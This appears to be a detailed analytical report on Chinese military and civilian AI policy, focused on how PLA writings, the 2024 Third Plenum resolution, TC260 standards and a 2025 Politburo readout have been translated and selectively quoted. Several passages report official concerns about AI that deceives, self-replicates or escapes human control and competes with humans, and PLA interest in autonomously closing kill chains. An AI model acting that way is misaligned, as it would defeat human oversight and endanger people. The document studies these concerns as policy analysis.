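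The 2021 five-year plan is nearly as authoritative and about as brief. In CSET's translation, it required the military to "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization".

White papers are weaker evidence of what the army has been told to do. The government writes them to explain its defence policy to the public at home and abroad, so they describe trends and justify choices. The 2019 paper is good evidence that Beijing saw the first signs of a new kind of war and was willing to say so, though it offers little evidence of how the PLA plans to fight one.

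The 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* has much more detail. Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the book marks "a decisive doctrinal turn" because it presents intelligentized war as the dominant form of future conflict. In Mayer's reading, the book treats machine intelligence and human-machine cooperation as the way to make better decisions than the enemy.

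How far this amounts to doctrine depends on the publisher. The 2020 edition comes from the National Defense University. Kania says the university has primary responsibility for educating officers, while the Academy of Military Science formulates strategy and doctrine and directly supports the Central Military Commission. The 2020 edition is therefore strong evidence of what the PLA teaches its officers, and far better evidence than Chen's article, but publication by the university does not make it doctrine for the whole army.

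Later evidence suggests that "codifies" is too strong. In September 2021 an article for CSBA reported that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition of zhinenghua, "let alone a formal plan". In June 2024 Bresnick found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and called the definitions purposefully vague. At the end of that year Chai and Hsieh thought the PLA might still change its basic strategic guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones.

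Articles in military newspapers rank well below all of these but are useful for a different purpose. The navy's newspaper ran Zhang's article in a series to help sailors understand intelligent warfare and the 2022 congress report. As its title indicates, it covers both what AI can do and what it cannot, which is some evidence that official enthusiasm left room for doubt.

In January 2025 PLA Daily, the army's main newspaper, printed Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. The second author, Hu Xiaofeng, has the same name as a major general at the National Defense University who, according to Kania, works on simulations of intelligentized war. If he is the same man, the article deserves more attention than Chen's did. But it would still be an essay by two people, and a headline presenting it as the PLA's plans for AGI would repeat the mistake of 2017.

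### Trust and human control

The doubts that Bresnick collected for CSET came mostly from the PLA and the defence industry. Of the 59 articles he studied most closely, authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 came from authors with no stated affiliation, from companies without clear defence links or from a ministry. The writers were not dissidents, since over three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the government.

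Many of these authors sound like American officials on human control. They worry that nobody can explain why an AI system recommends a strike, and that commanders will either distrust the system or rely on it too much. Some fear that losing control of such systems could start or widen a war. Others warn against using unexplainable AI in nuclear command or early warning. Bresnick presents these worries as a correction to some American accounts of Chinese thinking, citing the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as one such account.

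The practical complaints are more specific to China. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Some authors doubted that any amount of data could prepare a machine for a battle unlike earlier ones. Others proposed working around the shortage with methods that learn from a few examples, or through partnerships with commercial data companies. Most thought the United States was ahead.

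RAND's more recent study gives a different picture of the debate on control. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025, as well as newspaper pieces and officers' statements. They too found worries about scarce data, as well as about commanders who know too little about AI, hidden back doors in software, and "information cocoons" that could lead to bad decisions. But they found little about AI acting beyond human control or about escalation, and suggested that both topics might be blind spots.

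The two studies looked in different places, so comparing them doesn't show that PLA authors stopped worrying about control after 2022. Bresnick's search terms paired AI or machine learning with words such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon", which finds people who think about how wars start. (His appendix also lists the Chinese word for "deterrence" beside "nuclear weapons", which is either an error in the table or a gap in the search.) RAND's journals contained many engineering papers, on subjects such as recognising radar signals and planning the paths of drones, and such papers need not discuss nuclear escalation.

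Articles in the PLA's newspaper support this explanation. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese army colonel, drew on about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Their writers were still discussing risks that included loss of human control and unintended escalation. A fair test of whether the worry has faded would apply the same search to the same kind of journal in both periods.

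Most Chinese writing on command expects people and machines to share decisions. Iida (2022), in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, reports that PLA writers assume "human-machine collaborative decision making" will become the norm, with AI and officers making up for each other's weaknesses. General Liu Guozhi, who called military AI a chance to overtake on a bend, similarly expected the highest form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine.

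The PLA's habits of command could make it either more or less willing to rely on AI. Kania describes senior officers who distrust their subordinates and use information technology to bypass them, sometimes giving orders directly to small units. Such officers might welcome AI that lets them depend less on junior staff. They might also refuse to let a machine decide anything important, for the same reason they refuse to let junior officers do so. The Party also has reason to be cautious, since politically unreliable AI would be much more alarming in a weapon than in a chatbot. In 2017 Tencent shut down two chatbots after one or both had called the Party "corrupt and incompetent".

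### What the early warnings got right

People who took Kania's report seriously in 2017 can reply that events have supported it. Anyone who dismissed zhinenghua that year as the hobby of a few theorists was wrong. It was mostly a subject for academics and a few generals in the first half of 2017, but by the time her report came out in November, Xi had put it in a speech to the Party congress. It has since appeared in a white paper, a five-year plan and a second congress report, and in 2020 Xi named it with mechanisation and informatisation as the steps to a world-class military by the middle of the century. Jingdong Yuan, in *China and AI-Military Integration*, says the mandates of the 2022 congress are driving the present change.

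The reply is also somewhat persuasive on automation. RAND found officers writing about AI in "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Two officers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, the part of the PLA opposite Taiwan, described a system that works like a taxi app. Commanders would issue a list of targets without choosing the weapons. Software would compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and finish by "autonomously closing the kill chain" (自主闭合杀伤链). A major general in Henan province wrote of "instant kills". These writers include serving officers in combat units, and PLA Daily printed one or two articles a month on the theme.

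This is much better evidence of interest in fast, automated fighting than Chen's article, but it does not show a decision to give machines control. The brigade paper calls its software a decision-support system and describes people still issuing the list of targets. RAND also cautions that journal articles may not represent what the army actually does.

Equipment is harder to dismiss than articles about the singularity. Kania's report cites a 2016 patent from the National University of Defense Technology for a system that lets one person control several drones. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the same university were testing software with which one operator could control more than 200 drones, with the drones dividing tasks among themselves. One person cannot approve every move of 200 aircraft, so the operator must be supervising them, at least for flying and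 reconnaissance. That is close to what Kania described as "on the loop". Whether the PLA would let such a swarm open fire without human approval depends on its rules for authorising strikes, so translating those rules would be more useful than translating another article about the singularity.

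## The Third Plenum's call for an AI safety, or security, supervision system

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee promised to 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establish AI anquan supervision system". Anquan (安全) can mean either safety or security. If the Party meant safety, its leaders presumably fear what powerful AI might do, but if it meant security, they may only want to keep protecting networks and data and controlling what chatbots write.

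The promise to set up an AI safety, or security, supervision system is in the resolution of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. The Party's Institute of Party History and Literature produced the official English version, CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024).

### "Safety", "security" and "oversight"

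Sheehan (2024), a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, gave both the official English and a more direct translation in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. China Media Project used the same wording as his direct translation in September 2024. Interpret: China's translated excerpts from the Party's study guide to the resolution, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, use both "safety" and "security". Zhang and Li (2025), two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, chose "security" for the English title of their Chinese-language article, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*.

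| Source | The clause in English |
| --- | --- |
| Official English | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| Sheehan | "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" |
| China Media Project | "AI safety supervision and regulation system" |
| Interpret: China, heading | "establish a regulatory system for AI safety" |
| Interpret: China, text | "establish an AI security regulatory system" |
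| Zhang and Li | "Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System" |

The official translators added "to ensure", which has no equivalent in the Chinese. They also chose a mild word for jianguan (监管), which covers both supervising and regulating, whereas a body can oversee an industry without being able to forbid anything. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) weakened the word further by reporting that the Party had called for "monitoring AI safety". Chinese has a different word for monitoring a risk, jiance (监测), which the study guide uses two questions before the one on AI. The Economist was arguing that Xi took the danger seriously, so the more accurate "regulating" would have helped its case.

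Zhang and Li's "regulator" could make an English reader expect a new agency. The Chinese word, zhidu (制度), means a system of rules or institutions, and the Party could set one up without creating any new body.

The official English translation offers some help with anquan. Within one subsection, the translators rendered the word differently in "public security", "food and drug safety", "biosafety and biosecurity", "cybersecurity" and "the safety of artificial intelligence". They evidently knew the difference, since they used both safety and security for biology, and they could have used both for AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that translations of some earlier Chinese documents used "security" where this one uses "safety".

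The choice therefore looks deliberate, but it is better evidence of how the Party wanted foreigners to read the clause than of what the drafters meant. Mokry found that official English often makes Chinese aims sound milder, and by 2024 Western governments had used "AI safety" in the names of their own summits and institutes. A translation that leaves both readings open would be "establish a system for regulating the safety and security of AI".

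### Cybersecurity, medicines and natural disasters

Bit Wise found four mentions of AI in the resolution, which has about 300 reform measures, when selecting quotations for ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. The Party lists AI among the strategic industries it wants to promote and the fields in which it wants more international cooperation. The section on cyberspace and public opinion calls for improving (完善) the mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The promise of an AI safety, or security (anquan), supervision system is in a different part of the resolution.

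That part deals with national security, and the subsection is about threats to the public. It includes disaster relief, the safety of food and medicines, and early warning of biological risks. Sheehan concluded that the Party was thinking of large-scale threats comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He also ruled out "with confidence" that the clause was about what generative AI writes, because the resolution deals with that elsewhere.

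The verbs support him. The Party wanted to "improve" its management of generative AI, for which it already had binding rules, but to "establish" (建立) a system for AI anquan, which implies it did not think it had one yet. If the anquan clause had been about censoring chatbots, "improve" would have been the natural verb there too.

China Media Project quoted the sentence on generative AI and then presented the new system as something the Party had planned "in line with this goal". The resolution does not connect the two in this way, but a reader of the article would naturally assume that the system was meant for chatbots.

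But one adjacent clause does favour "security". It promises to strengthen the cybersecurity system (加强网络安全体制建设), and only a comma separates the two. The drafters may have thought of AI anquan as the next branch of cybersecurity, which in China includes control of online content as well as protection against hackers. The placement therefore makes it unlikely that the AI clause was only about content, but it doesn't rule content out.

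### The study guide

Two Party publishing houses, one under the Propaganda Department and the other under the Organization Department, issued the study guide to help officials understand and carry out the resolution. Question 97 is why China needs to establish the new system. Interpret: China translated the same Chinese phrase as "AI safety" in the question and "AI security" in the first sentence of the answer.

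The answer places AI within Xi's "overall national security outlook", a doctrine that extends national security far beyond defence. Another answer in the guide lists 16 of the fields it covers, including politics, culture, the deep sea and the polar regions. The answer on AI warns that the technology could affect economic security and social stability, and calls for stronger regulation and "forward-looking prevention" to minimise the risks. It names four problems: changes in employment, shocks to law and social ethics, violations of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. It does not mention AI escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

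They also write that general AI, "as represented by large models and generative AI", has already made a breakthrough. The Chinese term, tongyong rengong zhineng, clearly refers here to technology that existed in 2024. The writers leave room for worse dangers by calling AI a disruptive technology whose risks may be hard to foresee, but they do not warn of superhuman machines.

The guide's most famous sentence in English is about inefficient economic growth. The Economist's translation, in which China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety", makes it sound like a call to slow AI down. The Chinese is 摒弃以牺牲安全为代价的粗放增长, and cufang zengzhang (粗放增长) is a standard term in Chinese economics for crude growth, which comes from using more labour, capital and materials instead of using them better. Interpret: China translates it as "extensive growth", the usual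 English equivalent. The same paragraph of the guide calls AI an important engine of efficient growth, the opposite of crude growth.

"Uninhibited" is therefore a mistranslation. With the right word, the sentence is still a real commitment not to sacrifice safety for growth, but it no longer suggests that Beijing wants to restrain AI research. The paragraph's slogan is "development and governance at the same time".

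Interpret: China made two errors of its own in the next paragraph. It calls the 2023 meeting in Britain the "AI Security Summit", though the English name was the AI Safety Summit. The mistake hides one of the few places where anquan plainly matches the Western use of "safety", because that summit was about the dangers of the most advanced models. But in the same sentence, the guide uses anquan for the European Union's AI rules, which also cover matters such as discrimination in hiring. The guide seems to treat nearly all foreign AI regulation as regulation of anquan.

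The translation's other error is rendering 小院高墙 as "walled gardens", which in English usually means closed platforms such as app stores. The Chinese phrase is the standard translation of "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's description of its controls on technology exports. So English readers of this translation would probably miss that the official explanation of AI safety includes a complaint about American chip policy.

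### The hopeful reading

When the resolution came out, Sheehan wrote online that the clause was the "clearest indication we've seen that concerns about AI safety have reached top CCP leadership". He added that the leaders intended to act on those concerns, and called this a "big deal", according to Bit Wise. In October 2024, Ng (2024) of Concordia AI described the promise in *AI Policy in China* as "one of the strongest public signals" of such concern. She stressed the authority of plenum documents and the Party's placement of AI alongside biological security and natural disasters.

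The Economist went furthest, writing that Xi had sent his clearest signal yet that he took the "doomers" seriously, and explaining AI safety as the technology's potential to endanger humans. It added that Xi was said to have edited the study guide himself. Ng was more definite, naming Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee as co-editors. Even if their names are on the guide, that is little evidence that any of them wrote, or carefully read, the answer to question 97.

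Evidence beyond the plenum's clause also supports the case for hope. Sheehan traced how the concern had spread among Chinese scientists who advise the government. In 2021 Gao Wen, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper arguing that, without countermeasures, the result of self-improving AGI would "inevitably be catastrophic". In October 2023 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, co-wrote a paper with Western colleagues that warned of human extinction. A month before the plenum, Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work on AI. Sheehan also thinks academics have more influence on technology policy in China than in the United States, so the leaders had probably heard the argument from people they trusted.

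Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already called for AI to always remain under human control. That call concerns loss of control however anquan is translated, so it is clearer evidence on this point than the plenum's clause. But the initiative was addressed to foreign governments, while the resolution instructs the Party's own officials.

Sheehan's claim still holds up well if "safety" is replaced with "safety and security", because he warned readers about the double meaning and his argument relies on the clause's position and on the scientists. His article, published a month after his first reaction, was also more cautious, and left open which risks the Party had in mind and what it planned to do about them. The Economist's claim does not hold up. A clause that appears near disaster relief may well concern danger to human life, but the doomers fear human extinction,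 which neither the resolution nor the answer in the study guide mentions.

### Reasons for doubt

Chinese leaders had promised for years to make AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", in Sheehan's translation. He thinks they mostly meant national security and Chinese control of the technology. The study guide repeats the phrase twice. Chinese policy advisers like to quote an older Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Anyone who accepts this can treat slow progress in AI as an anquan problem that should be solved by building faster.

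Censorship is another reason. China Media Project noted that officials worry about AI output that harms "ideological security" (意识形态安全), meaning the Party's hold over what people believe. The committee that writes technical standards for the internet regulator had already published instructions for removing politically sensitive material from training data. China Media Project still accepted that AI safety had risen quickly on the Party's agenda, and wrote that many AI experts around the world would recognise the risks the committee later listed.

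The head of the internet regulator, Zhuang Rongwen, gave some support to this view in August 2024, when he explained to Xinhua how the plenum's decision would affect cyberspace. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. He wanted to prevent misuse that leaks personal information, generates false information or violates intellectual property. Such examples are natural in a discussion of cyberspace, but his agency does much of China's AI regulation.

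Other official commentary suggested the "safety" reading. In the weeks after the plenum, Sheehan found an opinion article in People's Daily that called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep large general-purpose models controllable. Western AI labs use similar vocabulary.

The clause is also only twelve characters long, but this matters less than it seems to. Bit Wise calls the resolution an abstract document that sets priorities, and many of its other promises are just as brief. The clause gives officials a task but is too short to specify which risks come first.

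In the abstract of their article, the Chinese economists Zhang and Li call the system a xianshouqi (先手棋), an opening move, for removing institutional obstacles and releasing new sources of growth. Rush Doshi translated the same board-game term as "offensive moves", which would make no sense here.

### The September 2024 framework

On 9 September 2024, seven weeks after the resolution, a national cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260 published the first detailed document, 人工智能安全治理框架. Its English version is titled *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). According to its introduction, the framework carries out Xi's initiative of October 2023. TC260 may therefore have begun work before the plenum, so the framework is only indirect evidence of what the Central Committee meant.

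It does show how broadly a Chinese regulator's experts understand AI anquan. They divide the risks into those inherent in the technology, which come from models, data and systems, and those from its use. The second group covers risks in cyberspace, in the physical world, to people's thinking, and to ethics. Under these headings the committee lists false output, discrimination, leaks of state secrets, crime, and help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also lists the "malicious" blocking of the AI supply chain by other countries, so American export controls count as a risk to AI safety.

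Loss of control comes near the end of the list. In China Media Project's translation, the committee does not rule out that AI could "independently acquire external resources, reproduce itself, generate self-awareness" and compete with humans for control. China Media Project calls this a "final flourish", which seems a little unfair, since few government standards bodies had written about such a scenario by then.

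China Media Project also translated the names of the two main groups as "endemic generative AI risks" and "application generative AI risks". The Chinese names don't contain "generative" or any similar word, and the translations leave out anquan. A reader would think the whole framework was about chatbots and image generators. The article's account of the resolution narrows its scope in the same way.

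The countermeasures are a better test of priorities than the list of risks, and they support the doubters' view. Concordia AI found that the technical measures included little to address biological misuse, cyberattacks or loss of control, although the committee called for research on explaining how AI reaches its results and for sharing information about accidents. The framework is also not binding. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as "enacted" in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, but China Media Project more accurately describes it as a roadmap, or even a wish list.

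The committee's other work was inconsistent in its coverage of long-term risks. In February 2024 it had published a technical document on testing generative AI that advised companies to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with chemical weapons. In May, according to Ng, the first draft of the national standard based on that document left these risks out. In January 2025 the committee proposed a list of future standards, and Concordia AI reports that some of them would deal with loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks.

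### What companies have to do

Binding rules show more clearly what the state is willing to enforce. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators have had to register them with the government. They must run the question-bank tests, which concentrate on political content, discrimination and commercial offences. They must also give regulators access before release and get approval from both provincial and national authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had passed.

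This system existed before the plenum and is the closest thing China has to a licence for AI. Ng argues that regulators could easily extend it. If they became worried about biological weapons, for example, they could require developers to test for that risk too.

In September 2025 TC260 issued a guideline on responding to AI emergencies. The resolution had put AI in a passage about emergencies, so the guideline was a good opportunity to follow its logic. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the guideline's three types of incident: harmful content, damage to or leaks of data, and cyberattacks. The highest of the four severity levels includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. An AI that passes on hacking techniques counts as a content problem, and loss of control is not on the list. Companies are supposed to prepare response teams, run drills and report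 serious incidents, which would also be useful in a worse emergency than those listed.

A month later, on 28 October 2025, China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added an article on AI. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, supply data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen what Concordia translates as "risk monitoring, evaluation, and safety/security oversight". "Safety/security oversight" is almost certainly a translation of anquan jianguan (安全监管), the same four characters as in the plenum's promise. Concordia accurately kept both senses of anquan by using a slash.

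The wording of the promise has thus probably entered a national law, but without the promised supervision system. The new article is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, and it gives developers no new duties and names no particular risk. Its place in a cybersecurity law somewhat supports translators who prefer "security", though lawmakers may have put it there only because amending an existing law was easier than passing a separate one on AI.

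| Measure | Content | Data | Misuse | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including biological weapons | Yes, with few countermeasures |
| Emergency guideline, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Briefly, for hacking | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Not named | Only as a resource for developers | Not named | Not named |

### Institutions and the policies of 2026

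Sheehan suggested in 2024 that new institutions would be a good indicator of how seriously the Party took the dangers of advanced AI. Shanghai and Beijing both set up local AI safety bodies that year, but Shanghai's dates from 8 July, a week before the plenum opened, so the resolution can't have caused it. A national counterpart to the foreign safety institutes followed in early 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also found references to AI safety in high-level plans for public safety and emergencies, which fit Sheehan's reading of the clause's position better than anything in the Cybersecurity Law. In April 2025 the Politburo discussed AI risks in terms that ChinaTalk considered much more specific than the plenum's.

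The clearest distinction between AI anquan and older kinds of security comes from a January 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that advises the industry ministry. The report contrasts AI anquan with "traditional" network security and data security, arguing that the risks of AI take more varied forms and are harder to test for, and that the old methods of management don't fit them well. The academy does not speak for the Central Committee, but its report shows that "AI security", in the sense of protecting networks and data, is too narrow a translation of AI anquan as at least some official writers use it.

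The government's annual work report of March 2026 called for "improving AI governance", the first time such a report had mentioned AI governance, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Most of the report's AI content was about spreading the technology through the economy. One contributor to the 2026 forum at DigiChina described China's usual method as "trigger-based regulation", in which the authorities let a technology grow and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. That method is hard to reconcile with the study guide's "forward-looking prevention", and it works better for dealing with false videos than with a catastrophe that might happen only once.

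Both readings have turned out to be partly right. Chinese officials and their advisers do include misuse and loss of control in AI anquan, so the clause is not merely a synonym for censorship. But the binding rules still deal mostly with content and data, so anyone who expected the Party to act first on the dangers that worry Western safety researchers was wrong. The resolution gives officials until 2029 to complete its reforms. The most telling change before then would be a compulsory test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, in the registration process that every public chatbot already has to pass.

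## Selective quotation by race hawks and by advocates of safety cooperation

On 25 April 2025, nine months after the Third Plenum promised a system for regulating AI safety and security, the Politburo held its second study session on AI, the first since October 2018. The state news agency Xinhua published the readout the next day. Within two weeks, English-speaking analysts had found in it a contest for supremacy, a plan to spread AI through the economy and an unusually strong warning about risk. Later that year, another analyst found a tacit endorsement of AGI. Most of them used sound translations but relied on different sentences.

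Race hawks and advocates of safety cooperation both have an obvious interest in the choice. The hawks argue that China is racing for AI dominance and that the United States must race to stay ahead. Advocates of cooperation argue that the Chinese government shares enough Western worries about AI for the two sides to work together.

### Twenty-four sentences

CSET translated Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) within two days. Ten of the translation's 24 sentences are each mainly about one of five themes. The table's first column of figures counts each sentence once, by its main subject. The second counts a sentence under every theme it touches on, so some sentences are counted more than once.

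| Theme | Main subject | Mentioned at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reliance | 1 | 2 |
| Applications | 3 | 5 |
| Competition | 1 | 2 |
| Risk and supervision | 2 | 5 |
| International cooperation | 3 | 3 |

Of the other 14 sentences, five are about resources and policy support, such as computing power, tax and education. Two combine several themes, and seven are formalities or background.

Someone who wanted to play down risk could report that two of the 24 sentences concern it, and someone who wanted to stress it could report five. The themes also overlap. An anonymous writer for ChinaTalk saw the passage on international cooperation as partly competitive, because Xi wants China to take the initiative in AI governance and build ties with the Global South. The number of sentences also doesn't show how much a theme matters. Self-reliance has only one sentence to itself, but Xinhua put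 it first in the headline.

CSET's translation also omits a sentence from the Chinese readout in which Xi admits to 短板弱项 ("shortcomings and weaknesses") in basic theory and core technologies. CSET split another sentence in two, so both versions have 24 sentences and counting them would not reveal the omission. In the sentence after the omission, Xi wants China to "face disparities head-on", but CSET's readers can't tell what the disparities are. Xinhua's English versions, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) and *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), both include the admission. So does CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which prints the Chinese and English together.

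CSET made two smaller errors with the same slant. It called China's industrial system "matchless", but the Chinese word, 完备, means "complete". It also dropped the words "with broad consensus" (具有广泛共识) from the sentence on global rules. These errors were probably accidental, since CSET's introduction mentions China's need for better chips and software.

### "Win the advantage"

Matthew Johnson quotes one phrase from the readout four times in his Jamestown Foundation article tracing AGI through Chinese policy. The phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, is genuine and literally means "occupy early opportunity, win advantage".

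| Source | 占领先机、赢得优势 in English |
| --- | --- |
| CSET | "seize this critical moment and win superiority" |
| Jamestown Foundation, three times | "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" |
| Jamestown Foundation, once | "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage" |
| CSIS | "take the lead and gain an advantage" |
| Xinhua, 27 April | "gain a first-mover advantage and secure a competitive edge" |
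| Xinhua, 29 April | "gain a head start and secure a competitive edge" |

The last four characters also appear in Xi's 2013 slogan, where the State Department translated them as "have the dominant position". CSET's "superiority" is nearly as strong. It is defensible, but CSET translated the same word, youshi (优势), as "advantages" in the readout's second sentence, which is about the new whole-nation system. The adjectives "critical" and "decisive" have no equivalent in the Chinese, which describes the opportunity only as early.

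The phrase "competitive edge" in Xinhua's translation is more openly competitive than the original readout, which never uses the Chinese word for competition, jingzheng (竞争). Mokry's findings would lead one to expect the opposite from an official translation.

The phrase is the first half of a sentence. The second half is the instruction, which is that China must achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools if it is to gain an advantage in AI. Xi obviously wants the advantage in any translation, but in this sentence he tells officials to support research and names no rival or endpoint.

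None of the six translations supports Johnson's conclusion that Xi's remarks tacitly endorsed AGI. A government could also want an advantage in industrial robots or medical software. The phrase doesn't show an escalation either. Johnson himself reports that Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI would help China win the initiative in "global scientific and technological competition", which is more explicit than anything in the 2025 readout.

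Still, Johnson did not pick an obscure phrase. *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), a report for the state newspaper China Daily, has it in the subheading: "Nation strives to gain first-mover advantage, secure competitive edge". If Beijing's own press presents the phrase to foreigners as the main point, they may reasonably quote it. Johnson also quotes the passages on basic theory and on industry, and argues that Xi gave frontier research and practical use equal weight.

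A second article, Jamestown Foundation's *Stabilization and ‘Struggle’*, takes its theme from a separate Politburo meeting on the economy, held the same day, which described an "international economy and trade struggle" (国际经贸斗争). The article connects AI with this "struggle", a word that is not in the AI readout. It also quotes Xi on seizing "the initiative" and places this in a global technological race, whereas Xi was referring to the initiative in AI "development and governance". The article does report the passages on early warning and on AI as a public good, but it presents these discussions of risk and cooperation within an account of a country preparing for confrontation.

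### Supremacy, continuity or adoption

DigiChina published specialists' views of the session in a forum, Webster and Loke's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*. Paul Triolo ended his contribution with "game on for AI supremacy". He quoted the sentence on chips and software, but not the one on winning an advantage. He thought Xi was responding to American technology controls and to a growing sense in Beijing that the United States intended to race towards AGI.

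"Supremacy" is Triolo's word; the sentence he quoted calls for hardware and software that are zizhu kekong (自主可控), which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable". Graham Webster, the forum's editor, explained in a note that this means free of troublesome foreign dependence or interference. The sentence is good evidence for Triolo's account of a leadership afraid of being cut off, but a country can want its own chips without wanting supremacy. CSET's wording could also mislead safety advocates, since "autonomously controllable" can be read as a promise to keep autonomous AI under control.

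Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since earlier Party statements. The readout does not mention generative AI, large language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is an older specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner acknowledged that the leaders might just be leaving newer subjects out of a text that outsiders would read.

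DeepSeek's language models had made headlines around the world three months earlier, and nobody thinks China's leaders were indifferent to them, yet the readout doesn't mention them either. The omission of AGI is therefore weak evidence that the leaders weren't interested in it, and no better evidence that they were. Johanna Costigan took Xi's call for a "paradigm shift" as one sign that policymakers are "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided it is useful and has basic safeguards. In the readout, however, Xi calls for AI to lead a paradigm shift in scientific research (科研范式变革).

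Other readers focused on applications. Kristy Loke concluded in the forum that Beijing thinks it can win the competition with the United States by adopting AI widely rather than by racing to AGI. The emphasis on applications appears in the headline and in five of the 24 sentences, but Loke added the comparison with an AGI race.

Rinehart's (2025) article for the American Enterprise Institute, *China's AI Strategy*, made a similar argument and contrasted Beijing with American officials who "obsess over safety". He quoted three paragraphs of the readout in full, on industry, policy support and international cooperation. He did not quote the paragraph on risk, which would have weakened his contrast, or the one containing the calls to win an advantage and to master chips. Rinehart did recommend reading the whole text. His conclusion was not reassuring either, since he thought China was positioning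 itself "to dominate the global AI landscape" through practical uses.

Reuters' *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025) opened with the urgency of closing the technology gap with the United States. Xi did mention gaps, and the United States is the country most likely to be ahead, but the readout names no country except China.

### "Unprecedented risks"

Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, picked out a different passage, noting that the Chinese government had never before called the risks of AI "unprecedented". The translation is sound, since the Chinese is 前所未遇, "never encountered before". Earlier in the same sentence, the government also called AI's opportunities unprecedented (前所未有). In the DigiChina forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia quoted both halves, while Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment quoted only the risks.

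Concordia's headline was less careful, calling the session a meeting on "AI development and safety" when the official topic was "development and supervision" (发展和监管). Supervision may well include safety, but the headline makes safety sound like half of the agenda. Below the headline, Concordia summarised the passages on competition, chips and industry before the one on risk, and acknowledged that the readout was "more generic" than it might have been. Wagner and Zhou added that Xi named no particular danger and that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Anyone who cites Concordia as evidence that Beijing has changed course leaves out these qualifications.

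Singer went further and took Xi's call for early warning and emergency response to mean that regulation was imminent. He was partly right, since the guideline on AI emergencies and the amended Cybersecurity Law followed within about six months, though neither dealt with loss of control.

Singer also thought Xi had borrowed the phrase "global public good" from international statements on AI safety, such as one that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk's writer found this plausible but noted that Xi's phrase is 国际公共产品, "international public good", and that "global" comes from Xinhua's English version. ChinaTalk calls this a mistranslation and thinks "international" leaves China freer to favour some countries over others, though the choice of adjective may not mean that much.

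The second difference matters more. The scientists had called AI safety a public good, whereas Xi was describing AI itself. A government can offer cheap models to poorer countries as a public good without agreeing to any limit on its own research. This part of the readout therefore supports hopes for shared access and common standards better than hopes for joint work on catastrophic risks. The paragraph on monitoring and early warning is better evidence for such joint work, and ChinaTalk's writer took it as a sign that top leaders were listening to safety-minded scientists.

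### Deception and biological weapons in a Chinese standard

Advocates of safety cooperation have also used one sentence from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). In it, the committee tells companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

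At least one English account wrongly attributes this sentence to an early draft. It appeared in the published version of a technical document, but not in the corresponding section of the draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The committee added it during the winter and had removed it by the time it published a draft national standard in May 2024.

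| Version | Published | CSET's translation | Sentence on long-term risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft technical document | October 2023 | November 2023 | No |
| Technical document | February 2024 | April 2024 | Yes |
| Draft national standard | May 2024 | December 2024 | No |
| Final national standard | April 2025 | May 2026 | No |

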